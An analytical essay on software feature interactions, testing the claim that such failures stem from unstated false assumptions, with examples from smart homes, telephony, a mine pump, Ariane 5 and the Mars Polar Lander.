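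A later paper, Parnas's *Methods for the Multi-Person Construction of Multi-Version Programs*, extends the idea to proofs. For each module, engineers list the properties it must guarantee and the properties it expects of other modules. They prove the guarantees as theorems, taking the expectations as axioms, and then use the theorems to prove the whole system correct. If every module passes and the system still fails, one of the axioms is probably false.

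### A feature as three descriptions

Zave and Jackson's framework allows a more exact statement of that suspicion. Classen, Heymans and Schobbens (2008), in *What's in a Feature?*, applied it to software product lines, families of products that a company assembles from a common stock of optional features. They compared eight published definitions of "feature" and found that these mixed the users' problem with its technical solution in varying degrees. Their own definition makes a feature a triple:

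f = (R, E, S)

The three letters mean the same as before, though Classen and colleagues write W for E. They call a feature consistent if R follows from S and E, but leave open how to show this. Tests are acceptable if the developers trust them enough, and so is an argument such as "Dijkstra programmed it", which appeals to Dijkstra's reputation for rigour.

For "follows from" they use the sign |∼, which stands for an entailment that need not be monotonic. A set of features interacts if three conditions hold:

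- Each feature alone meets its own requirements: Sᵢ, Eᵢ |∼ Rᵢ for every i.
- The requirements of all the features together do not follow from all their specifications and assumptions together.
- If the engineers remove any one feature, the requirements of the rest do follow.

The condition about removing a feature ensures that only the features responsible count as interacting. If two features interfere, they usually still interfere when a harmless third is present. In a system of 16 features, one interfering pair belongs to 16,384 sets of features, and without this condition nearly all of those sets could count as separate interactions.

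Adding a third feature can remove an interaction between two others. Classen and colleagues imagine two features that both print logs on the same dot-matrix printer. Each works alone, but when both are running, the first to access the printer blocks the other. A third feature that lets several programs use the printer at once removes the interaction. Each logging feature relies on the assumption that the printer is available when it has something to print. That assumption fails when the second logger is added and holds again once the printer can be shared.

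Zave and Jackson asked for two proofs, that E and S are consistent and that R follows from them. Classen and colleagues require six. None of S, E and R may contradict itself, neither S nor R may contradict E, and R must follow from S and E. In classical logic the original two are enough. If S and E are consistent and R follows from them, then all three can be true together, so no subset of them is contradictory. The extra checks still help an engineer locate the fault, and with a non-monotonic relation the original two do not guarantee that they hold.

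### The fan and the movement sensor

Their main example comes from Kolberg, Magill and Wilson's 2003 article *Compatibility Issues between Services supporting Networked Appliances*, which is about homes where software from several companies controls the appliances. One feature calls the police when there is a burglar. Another keeps the temperature within a range the owner has chosen, and may use a ceiling fan to do so.

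On a warm evening, the temperature rises above the range, and the heating feature starts the fan. The movement sensor detects the turning blades. The police-call feature receives the signal and calls the police, who find an empty house.

Classen and colleagues define R for the police call as notifying the police of the presence of burglars. The fan doesn't prevent that, because the police would still be notified if a burglar broke in while it was running. A false alarm violates R only if R also requires the system not to call the police when there is no burglar.

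The article leaves the details of its formulae to Classen's master's thesis, but a simple reconstruction shows what the proof has to do. Let *t* be a point in time. The first two lines below belong to E and the third to S:

BreakIn(*t*) → Movement(*t*)

Movement(*t*) → Signal(*t*)

Signal(*t*) → CallPolice(*t*)

These premises imply that a break-in leads to a call. They do not imply the converse, that a call means there was a break-in, because all three implications run in the other direction. The premises can hold even if the curtain moves in a draught, the sensor sends signals at random, and the system calls the police for no reason. Yet the definition of an interaction requires the feature to meet its requirement when it runs alone.

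The missing premises come from default assumptions in the event calculus, the formal language for events and their effects that Classen and colleagues used. In *The Event Calculus Explained*, Shanahan gives the example of a person who becomes happy when they eat. If they eat at 12:00, we can conclude that they are happy at 12:05, on the default assumption that nothing upsets them in between. More generally, the defaults are that no unexpected events occur and that actions have no unexpected effects. Mueller's *Event Calculus Reasoning Through Satisfiability* includes both defaults in the standard form of a problem description. Mueller also wrote the reasoning program that Classen and colleagues used.

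Often, as Shanahan shows, these defaults amount to replacing "if" with "if and only if". For the burglar alarm, this gives:

Movement(*t*) ↔ BreakIn(*t*)

Signal(*t*) ↔ Movement(*t*)

CallPolice(*t*) ↔ Signal(*t*)

The converse follows in three steps. If the system calls the police, there was a signal; if there was a signal, something moved; and if something moved, there was a break-in. The last step assumes that only burglars cause movement. Closure added this unstated assumption by making the one listed cause of movement the only cause.

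The heating feature adds a line of its own:

FanOn(*t*) → Movement(*t*)

When the program closes the longer list, it gets

Movement(*t*) ↔ BreakIn(*t*) ∨ FanOn(*t*)

A call to the police now implies only that there was a burglar or that the fan was on. The requirement no longer follows, and the program can report an interaction between the two features.

The program detects this interaction only because someone wrote that the fan causes movement. The heating feature's requirement concerns temperature, so its proof doesn't need that line. A heating company working alone would have had little reason to include it, or to choose the same word, "movement", that the alarm company used for what its sensor detects. Without the line, the requirements of both features would still follow from the combined descriptions, and the program would report no interaction even if the fan triggered the alarm and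 brought the police every warm evening.

Classen carried out the trial for the thesis, and one person described everything. Classen analysed a smart home with 16 features and specified a product with 11 of them in 30 formulae. The program found two interactions, one between the fan and the police call, and the other between a feature that makes an empty house look occupied and a feature that saves energy. Kolberg and colleagues had already described both conflicts, so the trial shows that the method can recover known interactions from a suitable model, but not that it finds new ones.

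Classen and colleagues claim only to show that the approach is feasible, and they say that their example and tool are not realistic. Scale is one obstacle, because the method checks every product separately. Even the simplified home in their article, with five optional parts, allows 31 different products.

### From two proofs to a false premise

The idea shared by work from Parnas to Classen and colleagues can be stated as a short derivation. Suppose two teams have each proved their own component correct, but the combined system violates one of the two components' requirements.

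1. E₁, S₁ ⊢ R₁
2. E₂, S₂ ⊢ R₂
3. Therefore E₁, S₁, E₂, S₂ ⊢ R₁ ∧ R₂.
4. In the combined system, R₁ ∧ R₂ is false.
5. Therefore at least one statement in E₁, S₁, E₂ or S₂ is false of the combined system.

Step 3 holds because classical logic is monotonic, so the second team's premises cannot remove R₁. Step 5 holds because a valid proof never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. In the lift example, the false statement is that the car coasts 8 inches.

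Step 3 also creates a problem for the 2008 definition. If each feature's requirements follow from its own premises, then in classical logic all the requirements follow from all the premises together. The definition requires that they do not, so no system could satisfy it under classical logic. Classen (2007), in *Problem-Oriented Feature Interaction Detection in Software Product Lines*, wrote the definition with the ordinary sign ⊢ and noted this problem in a footnote. The 2008 article therefore uses |∼.

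The argument still holds for the alarm, because the proof that it meets its requirement depends on more than the written premises. All three lines in the alarm's description remain true when the fan is running and the requirement fails: burglars still cause movement, movement still produces a signal, and a signal still produces a call. But the proof also relies on the event calculus's defaults. Shanahan explains that the technique behind them is equivalent to adding a formula to the premises that makes the list of events and effects as short as the written facts allow. With that formula included, the entailment is classical again, and the statement that only burglars cause movement is an ordinary premise that the fan makes false.

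So for logics of this kind the derivation still holds, as long as E₁ and E₂ include what closure added. An engineer can also find an unstated assumption by comparing the written premises with the closed ones.

Step 4 has a more serious limit. The derivation applies only if the combined system violates R₁ or R₂, but an interaction failure may violate a requirement that belongs to neither component. Kolberg and colleagues describe a climate service with separate parts for heating and cooling. The air conditioning cools the room until the heating starts, the heating warms it until the air conditioning starts, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

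Suppose the cooling component must keep the room from staying too warm for more than ten minutes, and the heating component must keep it from staying too cold for that long. Both can meet their requirements all night while working against each other and wasting energy. The owner wants the system to avoid this waste, but neither team was required to prevent it, so neither proved that the system would. The waste can occur even if every premise in both proofs is true.

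Each team may have assumed that no other machine would undo its work, but neither proof used that premise, so the derivation cannot show that they did. Strictly, then, the argument covers only failures of requirements that some team had proved for its own component, not every interaction failure. It also doesn't cover the handbrake that released when the air conditioning started, if the team had proved only that the brake comes off when the engine speeds up.

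### Four ways for a premise to fail

Even where the derivation applies, it shows only that at least one premise is false. Engineers still have to find out which, and it need not be an assumption that somebody forgot to write down.

Sometimes the assumption was written down. Parnas's slides *Modularization by Information Hiding* include a story in which compiler experts and database experts agree over lunch on the format of a control block, a small table of data that both their programs use. They write the format on a napkin, which somebody then punches, copies and files. Later the format changes but the napkin does not, and the components no longer work together. The assumption was documented but had stopped being true, like the lift's 8 inches.

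In other cases the false assumption was unstated, as with the fan. A software developer gave a real example in a comment on a 2016 summary of Parnas's 1971 paper. It involves Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large amounts of data. HBase, a database that runs on Hadoop, worked only if several parts of a program could write to the same output stream at once without corrupting it. According to Java's documentation, output streams need not allow this. Hadoop's streams happened to allow it, so HBase worked. Then Hadoop introduced encrypted streams that did not, and HBase broke. The developer adds that the Hadoop team often learns what other programs rely on only when it ships a new version and people complain.

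Combining components can also alter a specification. Zave discusses busy treatments, telephone features that decide what happens when the person called is already on the phone. Let B₁ offer voice mail whenever condition c₁ holds. Its developers specify and test it that way. The telephone company then adds B₂, which has higher priority and interrupts the existing call whenever c₂ holds. From then on B₁ acts only when c₁ holds and c₂ does not, either because developers have rewritten its condition or because the software that combines the features has the same effect. What B₁'s team believed about telephones and callers may all be true. The false premise is S₁, since B₁ no longer does what its own specification requires. (Zave considers this interaction intentional and desirable, so a false premise need not be anybody's mistake.)

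Finally, the premises may contradict each other, so no system could satisfy them all. In the second interaction from the trial, one feature switches lamps on to make an empty house look occupied, and the other switches unnecessary lamps off. If each team also assumes that a lamp stays as its own feature left it, the two sets of premises cannot both hold in a house where both features control the same lamp. The consistency checks matter most here, because a program that checked only whether the requirements followed from the premises would pass this house.

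This kind of contradiction overlaps with the other diagnoses, because in any actual house the lamp is either on or off, so at least one team's premises are also false. Engineers can find the contradiction on paper before anyone installs anything, but they cannot tell from it which premise to give up. "Failed assumption" may not be the best name for the problem. Kolberg and colleagues list "conflicting goals and broken assumptions" as the most common reasons for interactions, and they put the lamps under conflicting goals.

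Of these four diagnoses, only an unstated false assumption matches the original claim. The derivation alone cannot show that this diagnosis is correct in every case, or even in most.

### Whether the claim is true by definition

One can defend the claim against all these cases by stretching the word "assumption". On this view, B₁'s developers assumed that no feature with higher priority would be active, the two lamp teams each assumed that nobody else would touch the lamp, and the people with the napkin assumed that the format would never change. These readings sound reasonable, but the worry is that one could say something similar about any failure.

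The worry is easy to make exact. Take any case in which a component behaved as specified and its requirement still failed. Now consider the sentence

S₁ → R₁

which states that if the component behaves as specified, the requirement holds. Anyone who adds it to the premises can deduce R₁ from S₁ at once. In this case it is false, and hardly any engineer would think of listing it as an assumption. So there was a false, unstated assumption, and one can establish this without knowing anything about the failure except that it happened. The same reasoning would find a failed assumption behind a lightning strike or an act of sabotage.

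Nobody would offer S₁ → R₁ as a serious explanation, but more natural candidates have a milder form of the same problem, because there are too many of them. The alarm's designers might have assumed that only burglars cause movement. They might instead have assumed that the sensor responds only to people and that only a burglar would be in the house while the alarm was set, or that all other machinery in the room would be off. Each of these, with minor changes, completes the proof, and the fan makes each of them false. They point to different repairs: a second sensor to confirm a break-in, a sensor that can distinguish a person from a fan, or a rule that stops the fan when the owner sets the alarm. If the designers never wrote down or even considered any of these assumptions, there may be no fact about which one they made.

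The claim can also be true by definition, depending on how "interaction" is defined. *Foundations for Features* (2005), a short survey of existing definitions, reports that the term has proven difficult to define simply and precisely. One current definition, which Thüm's *Feature Interactions* takes from a 2013 book by Apel and others, describes an interaction as emergent behaviour that "cannot be easily deduced" from the behaviour of the individual features. On that definition, if the teams' descriptions had contained everything relevant in a usable form, somebody could have deduced the result and it would not have counted as an interaction. The claim that interactions come from incomplete descriptions therefore follows from the definition.

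The argument is true by definition, but it can still help engineers diagnose a failure. When an interaction fails, they know that at least one premise of the derivation was false, and they can check each premise if they have written them down. But the argument cannot show that unstated assumptions are the main cause of interaction failures, or that a company would have fewer failures if its teams documented more.

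For that, the claim needs conditions that a failure might not meet. Three seem necessary. First, the assumption was unwritten, meaning it was missing from everything the component's users received. Second, the designers could have known they were relying on it. Third, if they had written it down, an ordinary check by a person or a program would have shown that it was false for the combined system.

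The fan meets these conditions fairly well. The alarm's designers inferred a signal from a call, movement from the signal and a burglar from the movement. They only had to notice that nothing supported the last step, which they could have done without foreseeing ceiling fans. If they had written "only burglars cause movement", anyone with a cat would have objected that pets cause movement too.

HBase meets them too. Its developers could have checked Java's documentation and found that nothing guaranteed the behaviour they depended on. Hadoop's developers were in a worse position, because they had never decided to offer that behaviour and did not know that anyone was using it. Whether an assumption "could have been known" therefore depends on who is supposed to know it.

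The napkin does not meet the three conditions, because the assumption was in the files. B₁ does not meet them either, unless one rewrites its altered specification as an assumption about other features. The substantive version of the argument is therefore false as a claim about every interaction failure. The remaining question is how often failures meet the conditions, and answering it requires records of actual failures.

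If writing an assumption down would usually have exposed the problem, people who build components strictly from written interfaces should be able to combine them without trouble. Parnas tried something close to this with a class of undergraduates in the autumn of 1971. Twenty students, working independently from written specifications, each produced a module for a program that generates an index. Five of the modules failed to meet their specifications. The other 15 could be combined in 192 ways, and the students did not know in advance which combinations would be tested. Graduate students who knew nothing about the modules' internals tried 25 combinations, and all of them ran.

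This is encouraging but limited evidence. An indexing program does not interact with physical equipment such as fans or brakes, and one person had designed all the interfaces to fit together. The testers also had to reduce some modules' excessive requests for space, which suggests that the programmers had not allowed for what the other modules would need. Parnas observed that any new method works well when enthusiastic researchers apply it to a small problem. He then tried this one on a family of operating systems and found that "not everything can be hidden". The first version was for a computer without special instructions for input and output, so the lower levels of the design made no provision for them. When the group moved to a machine that had such instructions, it found that hiding them would make the system inefficient, and it had not yet found a structure that suited both machines.

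## Conflicting goals, shared resources and intended interactions

Engineers who sort interaction failures by cause usually use more than one category. Zave's FAQ sheet lists eight common causes, only one of which mentions assumptions. The sheet does not match its examples to causes, so some of the pairings in this table are debatable.

| Cause | A case from the FAQ sheet |
|---|---|
| One feature makes an exception to a more general one | Quiet Time turns away a caller for whom the subscriber had set up Selective Call Forwarding |
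| The parties to a call have conflicting goals | Carol blocks calls from Alice, who reaches her anyway through Bob's forwarding |
| Several features can treat the same condition | A phone is busy, and either voice mail or forwarding could deal with the call |
| One feature fills a role to which another refers | A sales group's number passes a call to Bob, and his personal voice mail answers it |
| A protocol for two parties serves more than two | Carol adds a third person to a call and hears no ringing tone |
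| Features rest on assumptions about technology, which changes | Call Waiting interrupts the picture on a video call along with the sound |
| Features compete for a shared resource | Two people's automatic callback features keep blocking each other |
| One signal has several meanings | The # key starts a new call in one service and is a command in another |

*A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, 1993) likewise sorts telephone examples by cause. Bredereke, in *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?*, lists the benchmark's classes as violated assumptions, limits on what the network supports, and problems intrinsic to distributed systems, such as contention for resources.

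Such lists don't refute the claim that unstated assumptions lie behind every failure, because a defender can reword most of the entries as assumptions, such as the assumption that a two-party protocol would have only two parties. Zave's earlier paper, *Feature interactions and formal specifications in telecommunications* (1993), also gives the claim some support. It showed how known formal specification techniques can eliminate many interactions, which one would expect if many of them came from gaps in specifications. The cases therefore need to be examined one at a time.

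The # key is a simple example of a conflict over a shared resource. A traveller uses a credit-card service to call her voice mail and presses #, as voice mail systems often require. The credit-card service treats this as a request to end the call and start another. Its designers had wrongly assumed that nobody would need the key for anything else during a call. According to Bredereke, Bell solved this by adding a new signal, holding # down for at least two seconds, so that callers could use both services.

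The caller's beliefs also matter, because she cannot observe when the credit-card service stops interpreting her keys and starts passing them on. In *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions*, Bredereke found that 8 of the benchmark's 22 examples involve users whose understanding of the system doesn't match its actual state, most often because they don't know how it behaves. Users are part of the environment, so a designer who relies on callers to know which service is interpreting their keys has made an environmental assumption, even if its failure looks like human error.

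Bell's repair suggests a test for harder cases, which is to replace the false assumption with a true one and check whether any specifications the machines could carry out would then meet both requirements. If so, the missing assumption explains the failure. Otherwise, naming a false assumption only redescribes a problem that better documents could not have solved. The claim does not apply to a third group of cases, in which the failure or the interaction does not depend on any unstated assumption about the environment.

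### Requirements that cannot all be met

Two people may know all the facts and still want incompatible things. If so, writing down more assumptions will not help them.

Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, studied the inconsistencies that arise when engineers collect requirements from many people. One kind, divergence, is weaker than outright contradiction. Divergent requirements can all hold together in some circumstances but not in others. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, restate the definition, writing "goals" and "domain properties" for what appear here as R and E. Requirements R₁, …, Rₙ diverge, given E, if there is a boundary condition BC such that

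- E, BC, R₁, …, Rₙ ⊢ ⊥
- for every *i*, E and BC are consistent with all the requirements except Rᵢ
- BC is not simply ¬(R₁ ∧ … ∧ Rₙ)

The first line means that nobody can meet all the requirements when BC occurs. The second means that dropping any one requirement removes the contradiction, so each of them contributes to it. The third excludes "at least one requirement fails" as a choice of BC. That statement contradicts "all the requirements hold" whatever the requirements are, so without the third line nearly any two requirements would count as divergent. The sentence S₁ → R₁ could have made the claim about assumptions trivial in much the same way.

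Degiovanni and colleagues' example is the controller of a pump in a mine. The pump should be on when the water is high and off when there is methane:

R₁: □(hw → ○po)

R₂: □(m → ○¬po)

Here hw stands for high water, m for methane and po for the pump being on. □ means "at every moment" and ○ means "at the next moment". The boundary condition is ◇(hw ∧ m), which means that at some moment the water is high and there is methane. The pump would then have to be both on and off at the next moment.

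A simple consistency check misses this because both rules hold in a mine where the water never rises. The stricter check in the 2000 reference model, which requires a permitted response to anything the environment may do, would catch it.

Denying that a boundary condition ever occurs turns it into an assumption. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) describes an algorithm that does this. After finding one boundary condition, it adds the negation of that condition to the domain properties so that the next one it finds will be different. The negation serves only the search, so using the algorithm does not require anyone to believe, for example, that high water and methane never coincide.

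The engineers who wrote the two rules may still have assumed that water and methane never come together, if each was thinking of one hazard. This assumption meets the three conditions from the last section because it was unwritten, they could have noticed it, and a miner could have refuted it immediately. But if they replace it with the truth, that water and methane can come together, no specification for the pump meets both R₁ and R₂, and somebody has to decide which rule takes priority. Calling this a missing assumption therefore only redescribes the conflict, although stating the assumption would have given the engineers a useful warning. They would still need to find out how likely water and methane are to come together and how severe the consequences would be, which *Goal-Conflict Likelihood Assessment based on Model Counting* (2018) treats as the next step after finding a conflict.

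The conflict is between the two rules the people at the mine wrote for the pump they have, not between their goals. Presumably they want the mine dry and they want no explosion, and a pump that cannot ignite methane would give them both.

The goals of telephone customers can conflict more deeply. Calling Number Delivery shows the caller's number to the person called, and Unlisted Number keeps a subscriber's number secret. The boundary condition is that a customer with Unlisted Number calls one with Calling Number Delivery. No telephone company could have assumed that this would never happen. Bredereke calls this a conflict of goals and suggests weakening one feature, for instance by displaying 1-111-1111-1111 for every unlisted caller. This keeps the number secret, but the person called still can't tell who is calling.

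*Feature interaction: the security threat from within software systems* (Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh, 2008) summarises a taxonomy by Cameron and others in which the same pair of features illustrates a violated assumption, namely that the caller's number would be available to deliver. The paper's table lists a nearly identical pair, one feature that presents the caller's identity and one that withholds it, under conflicting goals. Both labels are accurate, but here too, calling the failure a violated assumption only redescribes it, because learning that some numbers are secret does not settle whether the caller's or the recipient's wish should prevail.

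Their table also contains a mistake, or at least an oversimplification, in the other direction. A car has an anti-theft feature that locks the doors and a safety feature that unlocks them after an impact on the front bumper. A thief hits the bumper of a car waiting at an intersection with a hammer and opens the door. The table lists this under inconsistent requirements. The two features do conflict in a real crash, but Nhlabatsi and colleagues think it desirable for the safety feature to take priority then. The thief gets in because the safety feature treats every impact as a crash, much as the burglar alarm treated every movement as a burglar. A sensor that could distinguish a hammer from a collision would keep the thief out without trapping passengers after a crash, so the missing assumption does explain this failure.

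Because these labels are so loose, counting the entries in published lists of causes would be a poor way to estimate how many failures come from assumptions. Bredereke reports that Kolberg and Magill checked the benchmark against Tina, a radically redesigned telephone architecture, and still found interactions. The slides attribute them to "violated assumptions or conflicting goals" but give no numbers for either.

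### One printer and two logs

Contention for a resource seems to have a simpler cause, a shortage of that resource. In the example from Classen and colleagues, two features keep logs on the same printer, and whichever gets access first blocks the other.

The loggers fail because each assumes the printer is available whenever the logger has something to print. The correct assumption is that the printer prints a program's lines as long as no other program is holding it. With that assumption, each team could write a program that prints a line, releases the printer and waits for its next turn, and both logs would be complete.

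The third feature in the example, which gives several programs access at once, means the two teams don't have to do this work. A company that sells the loggers would then have to make sure that anyone who buys both also gets the third feature. Classen and colleagues would record this as a "requires" constraint in the product line's feature diagram. Without the third feature, the diagram would need an "excludes" constraint, which forbids selling the two loggers together.

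Taking turns does not help when there is a real shortage. Suppose that the printer manages 100 lines a minute and each logger produces 60. Together they produce 120 lines a minute, so the backlog grows by 20 lines a minute and reaches 1,200 after an hour. Each team had assumed that at least 60 lines a minute would be left for its own feature. If both had written this down, they could have found the problem before installation by adding the two figures, which is a strong practical reason to record such assumptions. But saying that the teams made a false assumption is another way of describing the shortage. No program can get 120 lines a minute out of this printer, so the owner has to buy a second one or log less.

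Contention can also occur without any shortage. Zave describes a feature called Call ASAP, which waits until the subscriber's phone and another person's phone are both idle, then calls the subscriber and then the other person. In Zave's example, Alice and Bob both activate the feature to reach each other while Alice is on the phone. When both phones become idle, the two copies of Call ASAP act at about the same time, and neither manages to call both people. Each retries after a timer expires and fails again, although the phones are idle between attempts.

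The feature's designers apparently assumed that a program calling two idle phones will get through to both. Testing the feature with a second copy running would have shown that it might not get through. If each copy waited a random time before trying again, one of them would very probably succeed soon. A missing assumption explains this failure too, since the designers did not consider a second copy of their own feature.

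### Sharing as the cause

If each logger had its own printer, the loggers would not interfere with each other. Nhlabatsi and colleagues argue more generally that features interact because they share context, meaning the parts of the environment that each feature's specification relies on.

They support this in three ways. First, they write the problem in Zave and Jackson's notation and trace violations of R₁ ∧ R₂ to whatever E₁ and E₂ have in common. Their example is a home with a single video recorder. The security feature uses it to record intruders, and the entertainment feature uses it to record the news from 7:00 to 8:00. If a burglar breaks in at 7:30, the recorder is busy recording the news.

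Second, they review the known sources of interactions and argue that inconsistent requirements cause trouble only when they involve something shared. For example, a recording feature and a playback feature conflict only if both use the same recorder and it cannot record and play back at once.

Third, they find shared resources in every type of interaction that existing classifications distinguish. Two features share a window when one opens it to let in fresh air while the other is trying to hold the room at 25°C. A power-saving feature shares an electricity supply with a burglar siren, and switches the siren off because its motor draws more power than average. Locking and closing share a door, so if somebody presses the lock button while the door is open, the bolt comes out and the door can no longer close.

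Under the sharing view, engineers look for things that two features share rather than for missing assumptions. They can list these things without knowing what anybody assumed about them. The sharing view also does not imply that somebody forgot something, so it fits the case of unlisted numbers, where two customers share a call and disagree about what it should reveal.

But features share things far more often than they fail. Two features can read the same clock for years without any trouble. To say why the recorder fails and the clock doesn't, one has to add that the recorder can do only one job at a time and that each feature counted on having it. That second part is an assumption. Sharing tells an engineer where to look, and the assumption is what the engineer should be looking for there. (In the recorder's case it is only a redescription, because one recorder cannot do both jobs at 7:30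 however well the teams document them.)

"Context" can also be used as broadly as "assumption". After a failure, one can reasonably say that the lift controller and the brake share the motion of the car, or that the fan and the movement sensor share a room. But if everything in the same building shares context, no failure in that building could count against the view.

One of Nhlabatsi and colleagues' examples, from Hall's work on email, doesn't fit their formula. GroupMail forwards every message sent to a group address to all the members. AutoResponder answers incoming mail while its owner is away. If somebody writes to the group while a student member is on holiday, the student's AutoResponder replies to the group address. GroupMail forwards the reply to everyone, including the student, and AutoResponder answers again, so the cycle repeats indefinitely.

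Both features meet their own requirements, so R₁ ∧ R₂ holds. As with the heating and air conditioning that worked against each other, the failure violates a requirement that neither team had, in this case that mail should not multiply. The missing-assumption claim does not cover this failure. Nhlabatsi and colleagues propose checking pairs of features against a third requirement that belongs to neither. According to their table of formal methods, none could detect such loops.

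### Overriding on purpose

Engineers intend some interactions. *Feature Modularity* (Atlee, 2015) lists intended interactions in cars, including one in which a feature overrides another feature's prohibition on using the navigation system. Zave complains that most of the literature treats all interactions as bad.

The busy treatments B₁ and B₂ from the last section show how an intended interaction works. The author of each treatment gives it a priority, and the software that combines them applies only the highest-priority treatment whose condition holds. Taken alone, the specifications of B₁ and the higher-priority B₂ are

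S₁: Busy ∧ c₁ → VoiceMail

S₂: Busy ∧ c₂ → Interrupt

The phone is to apply only one treatment to each call. So if both conditions hold, simply asserting S₁ and S₂ together leads to a contradiction. The priority rule produces something else:

Busy ∧ c₂ → Interrupt

Busy ∧ c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ → VoiceMail

These two lines imply S₂ but not S₁. When both conditions hold, the caller interrupts the existing call and does not get voice mail, although B₁'s description specifies it.

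The derivation in the last section took it for granted that a combined system satisfies all the specifications of its parts, as if to combine components were to join their descriptions with "and". Atlee leaves this open by writing ⊕ for whatever method the engineers use to combine features. Each feature F on its own satisfies its requirement Φ, but

F₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Fₙ ⊭ Φ₁ ∧ … ∧ Φₙ

This happens routinely when ⊕ follows a priority rule, but it could not happen if ⊕ meant "and", because classical logic is monotonic. Atlee also quotes Zave, who said in 2001 that she had been unable to think of one interesting assertion that would be true of a system combining all the features of the public telephone network.

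Without the rule, whoever adds B₂ has to go back to B₁ and change c₁ to c₁ ∧ ¬c₂. Ten treatments in a fixed order of priority would need 45 such exceptions, nine of them in the lowest, and adding a new treatment at the top would mean editing all ten. With the rule, the existing treatments stay unchanged. Zave therefore describes this kind of interaction as a by-product of the modularity that lets a company add features one at a time.

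B₁'s designers gave it a priority, which would be pointless if they expected it to be the only treatment. They knew that other treatments might override it, and their description of B₁ includes the number that determines when. So they did not assume that no higher-priority treatment would be enabled, and the missing-assumption claim does not cover busy treatments. Busy treatments are not a counterexample to that claim, because it is about failures and nothing has gone wrong. They do count against the argument for it, because the premise that does not hold is S₁, not a belief B₁'s designers had about the environment.

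The same mechanism can produce results that nobody wants. For example, when one of a subscriber's phones is busy, Voice Mail starts even though Parallel Ringing is still ringing the others. Software that resolves such conflicts at runtime still needs someone to specify which outcome is right.

Sometimes the right outcome depends on facts that the features do not record. Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. Zave asks whether a call to Alice should go on to Carol. It should if Alice is on holiday, Bob is her secretary and he is working at Carol's phone today. With the same forwarding settings, it should not if Bob is on holiday, Alice is borrowing his office and Carol is his secretary.

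A subscriber who forwards calls may want them to follow the subscriber to another phone, or may want another person to take them. A feature with only one kind of forwarding relies on the unstated assumption that this difference never matters. That assumption explains the failure, and correcting it makes it possible to treat both cases properly. Bredereke rewrote a set of telephone requirements with separate notions of a telephone device, a human and a user role. This gave two kinds of forwarding and two kinds of black list, and the interaction between screening and forwarding disappeared. A type checker then warned that both black lists replaced the same section of the requirements. Manual inspection showed that they contradicted each other, and Bredereke resolved the contradiction by adding another feature.

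## What accidents and bug studies show about unstated assumptions

Measuring how often unstated assumptions cause interaction failures requires records of real failures that are detailed enough to test the three conditions: the assumption was unwritten, the designers could have known they relied on it, and an ordinary check would have exposed it.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its guidance depended on two identical inertial reference systems, one active and one on standby, which calculated its attitude and velocity from gyroscope and accelerometer readings. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what went wrong.

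One part of the software aligned the unit on the launch pad and had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let the launch team resume an interrupted countdown without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The team did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the function, but the project kept it so that the rocket would share software with its predecessor.

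The alignment software calculated the horizontal bias, a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it to a 16-bit integer. Such an integer cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds into the sequence the value exceeded that limit. The standby unit shut down its processor, as the specification required after any software error, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

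The false premise was that the horizontal bias would always fit into 16 bits. It is hard to say whether anyone had written this down. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an overflow error. They protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80% and believed that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this decision. But the board found no justification for it directly in the source code, and concluded that the amount of documentation had "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" the assumption from outside reviewers.

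The assumption was effectively unstated for those reviewers, so the accident fits the original claim, though imperfectly. The designers could certainly have known about the assumption, since they had singled out this variable. The board also describes how the supplier could have exposed it, by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated accelerometer signals for the predicted flight. Nobody ran this test, mainly because the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

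That specification therefore lacked both figures an engineer would have needed to compare: the range the software could handle and the velocities it would meet. The board believes that a mandatory statement of the unit's limits would have revealed the mismatch. It probably would have, although somebody would still have had to look up the trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight control system could also have revealed it, but in 1992 the project decided to use a software model in place of the real units, partly because other tests were supposed to have qualified those units already.

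The rule that a unit should shut down after an error rested on a second premise that failed, that errors come from random hardware faults. If they do, the standby is almost certainly healthy. But both units ran the same software, so they failed in the same way. The board attributes this premise to the "culture within the Ariane programme". The supplier had only followed its specification, and the reason for the written rule may not have been recorded.

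Correcting either premise might have saved the rocket. Engineers could have protected the conversion or switched off the alignment function at lift-off, or they could have let the units keep sending their best estimates. Because these repairs were available, the missing assumptions explain the failure rather than merely redescribe a conflict. But no single assumption caused it, and the board recommended changes of both kinds.

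### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent in December 1999. *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, given to Congress, describes the most probable cause. When the lander's legs unfolded, they set off spurious signals in the touchdown sensors. The software registered these as a touchdown and shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air.

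The false premise here is that a signal from a leg sensor means the lander is on the ground. It has the same form as the burglar alarm's premise that only burglars cause movement. According to NASA's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander*, engineers knew that the sensors gave a momentary false signal when the legs unfolded, and the software was supposed to ignore it. But the requirement did not describe the event, and the software's designers did not allow for it. The people who had studied the legs could have refuted the premise at once, but their information had not reached the people who relied on it. This unstated false assumption therefore meets all three conditions.

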